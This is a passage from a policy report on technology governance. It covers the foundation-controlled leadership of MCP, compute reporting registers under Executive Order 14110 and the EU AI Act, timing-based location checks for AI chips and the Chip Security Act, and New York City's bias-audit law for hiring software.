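| Who chooses the leaders | Mostly a committee of ten randomly selected participants | MCP's leaders join by invitation; eight companies appoint all but one member of the foundation's board |
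| Length of service | Mostly two-year terms | Lead maintainers serve for life |
| How participants can remove a leader | Twenty eligible participants can start a recall | No procedure |

The eight companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Between them, they also employ all of MCP's lead and core maintainers. The foundation's charter allows no more than eight members at this level. The next tier shares one board seat, and the lower tiers have none. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter for the first three years. The foundation has since announced 97 new members, who gain at most a share of that one seat.

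The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of draft documents from 2010 to 2019. But MCP's governance is unusual within the Linux Foundation too. PyTorch, a widely used AI software project at the foundation, also has a lead maintainer with final authority, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

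The best argument for a small group is speed. Aaron Parecki helped write both MCP's authorisation rules and the IETF draft behind its new registration method. An IETF working group had only recently adopted the draft when MCP put the method into its November 2025 specification. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) was still a draft a year later. MCP's maintainers replaced their first choice, dynamic registration, within eight months, whereas DNSSEC's designers took eight years to publish a workable revision. But MCP could move quickly partly because OAuth and the draft already existed, and a slower process might have rejected dynamic registration at the start.

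Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control could help security, since a few people can make it a priority for everyone. They point out that the leaders could also block a safeguard their employers dislike, but don't accuse anyone of abusing this power. Dissatisfied developers are free to copy the code and start a rival, though most of the companies whose support they would need already back MCP.

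Several of the eight companies also make the applications through which people use agents. They could have these applications block connections to servers without adequate protection, as browser makers had their browsers reject certificates missing from public logs. The companies would be free to decide whether and when to do so, because neither users nor most server developers have a vote.

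## Registers of large training runs and computing clusters

A compute register is a record of who is training the largest AI models, or of who owns the computers that could train them. Companies gain almost nothing by registering, so a register depends on a government willing to require one. The government learns something from the first company that reports, even if no others do, so a register avoids one difficulty that held back DNSSEC and agent IDs. The United States surveyed its leading developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent register that September, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal four months later.

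### Why researchers chose to count compute

A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power to train a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm in secret, but a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of electricity. Cloud companies already track each customer's computing hours for billing.

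Very few companies design or make advanced AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for contract manufacturing of advanced chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing AI chips for data centres.

Training is also easier to detect than later use. A finished model runs on a small fraction of the hardware that produced it, and a thief can copy it to other machines, so regulators would struggle to find every copy. Sastry and colleagues accept that a register would miss small, specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute. They also expect the compute needed for any given ability to fall over time, a decline that mattered a great deal by 2026.

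### Directories, inspections and identity checks

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the most ambitious design, which would let even rival governments check each other's training runs. It works like this:

1. Each data-centre AI chip saves, at random moments, a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a full record of every training run. On computers that both sides trust, it shows that the recorded run would have produced those fingerprints.
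3. Governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory, and inspectors check a random sample.

Large runs are easy to catch this way. Suppose a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and secretly trains a model with 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations over a year. By Shavit's figures, the run would occupy about 4,000 chips, or 4 per cent of the total. Some of those will have saved nothing in the month before an inspection, so a chip picked at random has about a 3.8 per cent chance of holding evidence. The chance that *n* inspections find at least one of these chips is 1 − (1 − 0.038)ⁿ, which reaches 90 per cent at *n* = 60. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would occupy only ten of the 100,000 chips, and catching it would take about 24,300 inspections a year.

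Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough for training runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. But nobody had a secure way to verify a developer's records, and hundreds of thousands of chips already in use lacked the features the design required. The directory needed less invention, because it extends the tracking that companies already do to comply with export controls. Later proposals to check the location of individual chips build on the same idea.

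*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a step a government could take sooner, which is to require cloud companies to verify the identity of any customer whose computing use approaches a threshold, as banks must do for their customers. The companies would record the customer's directors and ultimate owners, and report high-risk cases to the government. A cloud company can calculate a customer's computing use from its bills without looking at the customer's data. It can also cut off a customer's access, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

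Banking history suggests how these registers could fail. From 1972 to 1985 American regulators did not enforce the duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but some customers began splitting their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. A developer could similarly split its work among several cloud companies, and antitrust law may restrict what those competitors can tell each other.

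Sastry and colleagues discuss reports from developers and cloud companies, along with an international register of chips, though the 19 authors disagree about which measures are desirable. They warn that a regulator with this information would be an attractive target for spies. Its staff could also take what they learned to a competitor or another country.

### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 survey

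President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful models with possible military or criminal uses, and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The initial threshold for a model was 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For a cluster it was 10²⁰ operations per second.

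Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. It then proposed to make the reports permanent, in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover:

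- its training plans, and how it protects the training process from attack;
- who owns and holds the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned;
- the results of safety tests, including whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Neither the public nor other developers would have seen the answers, because the bureau was relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supplies. The act bars the bureau from publishing such information unless the President finds that keeping it secret would harm national defence.

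The reporting burden was small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person. The threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the register would have started with few or no models and added more as models grew. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), representing the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to the use of compute thresholds.

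Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Commerce never finalised the rule, and AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists it as a proposal under the title *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The register had been specified in detail and used for a single round. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so the department probably still had the power to survey developers, but it no longer had instructions to do so.

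### Cloud customers and chip exports

The cloud identity rule began separately, on January 19, 2021, the day before Trump's first term ended, when he ordered Commerce to propose identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies to defend against hackers. Commerce proposed them three years later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). By then Biden's order had added a duty concerning AI. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a cloud company would have had to report a transaction if it knew, or deliberately ignored signs, that the transaction could let a foreigner train a large model useful for cyberattacks.

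This rule also remained a proposal, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025. It would have covered less than Egan and Heim wanted, because it left out American developers renting American chips.

The chip export framework of January 2025, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have given the US government information about large clusters abroad. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its tiers. Most countries faced a cap on chip imports, which could rise if the companies running data centres there met security standards and accepted strict reporting rules. Arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could get no advanced chips. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of models above a compute threshold.

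According to GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would rescind it. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the bureau's staff were told not to enforce it in the meantime. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* reports that the older licensing rules for China stayed in force, and that the bureau reminded exporters of this a year later.

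Commerce planned a replacement that would share American technology with "trusted" partners (Baker Botts, *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*). It sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The draft would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration (Freifeld).

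In November 2026 Commerce did act on cloud access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres will presumably have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, which is part of what Egan and Heim proposed. But the rule doesn't create a record of training runs.

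### What Europe and California collect

The European Union set its threshold in a statute, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies this way, without revealing the developers' trade secrets.

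California's SB 53 and New York's law both use the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers they cover, but neither state runs a register of training runs. In California, large developers publish their safety plans and a report on each new model above the threshold, and send confidential summaries of some risk assessments to the state's emergency office.

| Scheme | What it records | Who can see it | Position in late 2026 |
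|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's chip directory | The owner of every data-centre AI chip | Governments and inspectors | Proposal |
| US reporting rule | Runs above 10²⁶ operations, large clusters, security measures, safety tests | Commerce Department | One survey in 2024; rule never finalised |
| US cloud identity rule | Foreign customers; those training large models | Cloud companies; Commerce for the reported cases | Never finalised |
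| EU notification | Models above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission; the public sees a list | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, model reports, risk summaries, incidents | The public for plans and model reports; the state for the rest | In force |

### How a large model stays under 10²⁶

The usual estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

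A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. This is nine times the European threshold and just under the American threshold of 10²⁶. The developer could train on another 3.3 trillion tokens before reaching the American threshold.

After this first stage, developers train a model further so that it follows instructions and solves problems. If that took another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. The American draft doesn't make clear whether the developer would then have to report. It counts later stages as training, but applies the threshold to a "training run" without specifying whether successive stages make up one run or several. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could have argued that the stages were separate runs. The European threshold applies to the cumulative total, so this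 argument wouldn't work there.

The cluster threshold would still have left a gap. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so reaching the threshold of 10²⁰ takes about 100,000 of them. A cluster of 30,000 would be well below the threshold but could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days at 40 per cent of its top speed.

### Claude models below the threshold

The example is fairly close to current practice. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, added on social media that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training,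 as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong.

A list of runs above 10²⁶ would therefore have left out most of the year's Claude models, but Anthropic might still have been on it. Kaplan's "most" suggests that some models crossed the line, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the largest ones did. One reportable run might have been enough for Commerce to ask about the others, because the draft's definition of the models its questions must cover is based on capabilities and includes no compute figure. Anthropic could have disputed this, since the draft's introduction says the duty is meant for models that meet the technical thresholds.

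Companies that follow the leaders are a bigger problem for the register. Nesov gives the example of a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train when it was new. If better methods make training three times as efficient, a competitor can match it with 10²⁶. After a little more progress, the competitor's model falls below the threshold, and if all its models do, the company never enters the register. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. That seems right for agreements with a fixed threshold, but the executive order let Commerce revise its threshold, and Egan and Heim had recommended regular reviews for this reason.

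Lowering the threshold, though, would give a regulator more reports to read and make hidden runs harder to find. With chips working at 40 per cent of top speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and one of 10²⁵ takes about 2,900, which many more organisations can obtain. In Shavit's table, a run of about 10²⁵ operations requires 771 inspections a year in a stock of 100,000 chips, compared with 60 for the run of 1.27 × 10²⁶.

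Developers have begun to discuss a different measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more chips, so it wouldn't go out of date in the same way. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out everything a model learns in later stages. A cloud company also can't calculate loss from a customer's bill, so a register based on it would have to rely on developers' own figures or on inspectors with access to the models.

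### Why the United States has no register

The immediate cause of the draft's failure was that a new president revoked his predecessor's order. Technical problems had little to do with it, since developers know roughly how much compute they use and Commerce had already collected one round of answers. A fixed threshold would have weakened the register later, but the draft had failed well before Anthropic's disclosure.

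Industry opposition is also a weak explanation for the loss of the reporting rule. Few companies would have had to report, reporting would have taken little work, and Microsoft itself had called for identity checks on cloud customers. Companies may well have lobbied against the rule in private, but the public record doesn't show that lobbying caused its loss.

The legal basis made the register easy to end. To use the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department had to argue that it needed the results of safety tests to keep military suppliers competitive, and nobody had tested that argument in court. More importantly, Congress had never passed a law requiring the reports, so one signature was enough to end the American duty. Ending the European duty would require an amendment to the AI Act.

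A change of president doesn't explain everything. The cloud identity rule began with an order from Trump and was still unfinished almost six years later, after long periods under both parties. The same administration produced and withdrew the 2026 export draft. In both cases officials apparently couldn't agree on how much to burden American companies for security, or didn't consider the matter urgent.

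The November 2026 rule shows how fast the government can act. Commerce filed it on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to that month's scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Lawyers had expected parts of it, so the scandal probably sped up work that was already under way. The rule's stated purpose is to close a way around existing export controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Keeping chips from China has support in both parties, which a register of American training runs never had.

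For now, outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power among uses, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. No federal rule requires Anthropic to continue or its competitors to do the same.

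## Location checks for AI chips

A location check tests whether an AI chip is still in a country where its owner may lawfully keep it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China, but a buyer in a permitted country can resell them, and the Commerce Department often cannot tell. Researchers have proposed checking location by having each chip answer timed signals from trusted servers. In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act, which would require some kind of location check, was probably about to reach a vote as part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia, whose trade association opposed the bill, had just announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own location software.

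### How many chips get through

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations and reaches nearly 300,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its median estimate, which includes undetected smuggling, is 660,000 (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of China's total AI computing power. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. The two figures need not conflict, because a newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent.

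Restricted chips take several routes. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace some that Chinese universities bought and others that passed through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months.

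Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. Two days earlier, in more than 11 hours of closed questioning in the House, he had argued in his defence that Nvidia had not known about the smuggling (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The testimony settles whether smuggling happens, but the number of chips smuggled is still in doubt (McGuire, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

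### Timing a chip's reply

The leading proposal relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A check would work like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, to confirm which chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.
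4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds,

distance ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia but no part of mainland China. Even the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, and a signal in fibre would need almost 20 milliseconds to get there and back.

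The calculation gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. A chip 300 km away might take 8 milliseconds to reply when the theoretical minimum is 3. That reply would show only that the chip was within 800 km of the landmark. A fast reply does prove that a chip is close, as long as its key is still secret.

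The method's usefulness depends on geography. Hanoi is about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary delays could easily make the reply later than that. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, accepts that the method is much less precise than GPS. But GPS is easier to falsify, and export enforcement usually requires knowing only which country a chip is in.

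### Silent chips and distant users

Some chips will not reply. The owner may have switched them off or sent them for repair, or a smuggler may have them, and inspectors would have to visit the sites to find out. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that timed signals would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" expense.

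Suppose, for illustration, that American companies have exported a million chips, smugglers have diverted 1 per cent of them, and none of those 10,000 gives a satisfactory reply. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the other 990,000, or 19,800 chips, fail to reply for innocent reasons. Investigators then have 29,800 leads, and about a third of them are diverted chips, compared with one in a hundred if they inspected chips at random. The difference matters a great deal because the Bureau of Industry and Security has few inspectors for the job.

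Regulators also can't learn much about who is using a chip from its location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a server in Singapore could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In the opening statement at Huang's hearing, committee chairman Senator Tim Scott has since cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every location check, but the November 2026 licensing rule on remote access deals with this problem separately.

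### From a think-tank paper to the defence bill

IAPS recommended combining timed signals with a central register of chips, similar to Shavit's earlier directory. A separate implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, drew on interviews with seven professors. Others then built working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act. A prototype shows that existing chips can run such a check, but not how often the check would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips in other companies' data centres.

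Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025 (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a Senate version earlier that month. Cotton's bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. One of the House sponsors, Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, is a former physicist who has designed computer chips. He had told Reuters that Nvidia's products already had much of the necessary technology built in, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

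The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. Supporters then hoped to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November lawmakers were considering adding three chip-security bills to it, including the Chip Security Act.

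On December 3, the day of Huang's testimony, Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The best known of the three would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is most likely among them, given November's list. As of December 5, the Act was not law. Negotiators could still change the defence bill, and its final text was expected within days.

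### Audits, attestations or signals

Despite its reputation as a tracking bill, the committee's text would not necessarily make any chip send a signal. It calls for a "chip security mechanism" and lets the Commerce Department decide which kinds to accept. The main options are as follows:

| Option | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories | Someone visits the approved site and counts the chips | Cost rises with the number of sites, and the text does not require surprise visits |
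| Attestations | A company declares where its chips are | Depends on the honesty of the company under scrutiny |
| Location signals | The chip replies to a server when it comes online | Silence is ambiguous, and each region needs landmarks |

Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and only with techniques already feasible when the bill became law. If President Trump signed the bill in December 2026, exporters might have no new duty until December 2027. At the rate Tavenner cites, smugglers would divert about 225,000 more chips in that time, though recent enforcement may have slowed them. The duty would cover chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers abroad, so it would not cover chips already in China.

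Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act is too loose and too slow. It asks for "periodic" audits, but Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections, so that sites have no time to prepare. The May 2025 version had shorter deadlines, and Rehman suspects that industry lobbying lengthened them. Rehman has no legal training and offers no direct evidence that lobbying had this effect, but the objection to predictable audits is right.

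The complaint about timing is weaker. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that would take about a year to put in place, so the deadline is close to what supporters of verification consider practical. CSET recommends letting companies test different methods before the government settles on one. It considers signal-based checks, with inspections to follow up leads, the best long-term system, because inspections alone become too expensive as the number of chips grows.

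The committee's text would allow Commerce to accept audits indefinitely. The lack of a deadline makes this flexibility riskier, since the department never finalised its rules on training runs and cloud customers. A deadline in a statute would at least be harder to ignore than one in an executive order.

### What Nvidia said in private

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when chip tracking came up in technical discussions (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

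Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia "never put anything in writing". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes this remark. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But Foster's account is believable because, as the CAIS Action Fund points out, Nvidia has publicly said that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". The association also represents other chipmakers, which may find the checks harder to implement than Nvidia would. It could sincerely doubt that the whole industry can comply even if its largest member is confident.

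The objection that the technology is untested is harder to dismiss. Trade groups want proof that it works at global scale before any mandate, and the CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. CSET's trial period would be a sensible solution, because companies would have to deploy something and the government would learn how often it fails before choosing a permanent method.

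Nvidia has commercial reasons to resist location checks. It gets paid for a chip whether or not the buyer resells it, so effective checks could reduce its sales. Nvidia would also get information it might prefer not to have. Huang's defence in the House was that the company was unaware of the diversion, and one Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to find out what officials had told it. That defence would be much harder to use if Nvidia received a daily list of missing chips, and Cotton's version of the bill would require it to report what it learned. These incentives all favour delay, though they don't show why Nvidia acted as it did.

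According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Their lobbying covered the limits on sales to China, which threaten far more revenue than location checks do.

Some of the bill's supporters have money at stake too. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, and its sales page, *Location verification for export controls*, invites chipmakers to book a demonstration. *The Chip Security Act*, which GeoComply published with ASF in February 2026, urges Congress to pass the bill and make location verification a core part of export controls. A mandate would create customers for GeoComply, so its assurances that the technology is ready deserve the same caution as the chipmakers' doubts.

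### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's location software is already in use. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays, so it apparently relies at least partly on the timing method researchers had proposed.

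Nvidia has since made the tool less voluntary. It first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme for official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), and customers can use it to show the Bureau of Industry and Security where their chips are.

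The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, probably no more than a few per cent of the millions Nvidia has sold. Most of the covered chips belong to customers who agreed to monitoring, who are presumably the least likely to be smugglers. The new requirement should reach some riskier buyers, but it still leaves out other kinds of customer, such as the universities in Kondi's study.

Nvidia could be a gatekeeper for chips, much as browser makers were for websites. It designs most of the world's AI chips, and it can refuse partner status, support or future sales to customers who won't install its software. But browser makers lost little by pressuring unencrypted sites, whereas Nvidia would be pressuring its own customers. It didn't announce the broader requirement until a week after Huang's return as chief executive, when Congress was investigating and a mandate was in prospect. The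 timing suggests that political pressure prompted the announcement more than any technical advance did.

A company that polices its own sales has a conflict of interest. CSET therefore recommends that an independent organisation, certified by the government, run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports. It also recommends that a single body track where each chip is supposed to be, even after it has changed owners several times. Fleet Intelligence meets neither condition while Nvidia runs it and customers supply the evidence.

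### Back doors and foreign buyers

The industry's most serious concern is that buyers abroad will stop trusting American chips. A chip that responds to an outside server gives hackers another target, and foreign governments may see it as a means of American control. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that back doors and "kill switches", which let someone disable a chip remotely, would help hostile hackers and damage confidence in American technology. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

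Supporters reply that the Chip Security Act contains no kill switch, and that chips already report their temperature and power use, so answering a location check would reveal little more. This is a fair description of the bill, but buyers planning data centres that will run for years may reasonably worry about later laws. Foster's original 2025 plan included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, and Foster now intends to propose a law requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be checked before they could connect.

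Lost sales are hard to estimate. The law already forbids sales to smugglers' customers, so the industry can't fairly count those as losses. The relevant losses are sales to lawful buyers who choose a Chinese chip, or a less capable one, to avoid being monitored. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed a milder design in which the chip's owner uses the software to prove that the chip isn't in China. The American government would learn less about where the chip is, and some buyers might find that easier to accept.

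Governments could also reward exporters for accepting checks. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes easier access to allied and neutral markets for companies whose chips have safeguards, which would give Nvidia a commercial reason to develop them. The US Commerce Department included a similar incentive in its January 2025 export framework, which it later dropped. Under that framework, certain data-centre operators could qualify for authorisation if they verified that their chips had stayed in the approved country, and the rules named delay-based checks as a way to do so.

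## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires audits of hiring software. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and employers that break it face daily fines. Yet Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found them for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. The most likely reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders can rarely check.

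### Whom the law covers and what they must publish

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that screen CVs or score applicants for "culture fit". It covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods and "substantially" assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The job must be at an office in the city, or be a remote job attached to one. The law covers early screening of applicants, but not searching a database for people to invite to apply.

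According to City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which collects the law, the rules and official guidance, an employer or employment agency with a covered tool must:

- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year;
- publish a summary on its website, with the results for each group and the date it began using the tool;
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

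The law places no duties on the company that made the software. Employers must include instructions for requesting an alternative process in their notice, but they don't have to provide one. They also don't have to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Employers post the results on their own sites, and the city doesn't collect them in one place.

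### How the impact ratio works

The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 30 per cent of applicants in one group and 50 per cent in another, the first group's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool would have had to select 40 per cent of the first group to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio.

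For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a large disparity. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while members of one group rarely get interviews.

Auditors also leave out applicants whose sex or race they don't know. Suppose that 50 more people in the example applied without stating their group. If they all belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them all, that group's rate would be 30 out of 150, or 20 per cent, and its ratio would be 0.4. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 53 per cent, higher than the other group's. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of audits lacked this information for some applicants. Where they could do the calculation, 70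 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that these applicants resembled the rest.

Another problem comes from combining data. The rules let several employers share one audit, which may merge results from different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between a ratio for one position and a ratio for the merged data. An invented example with two jobs shows how much this can matter:

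| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio of B's rate to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
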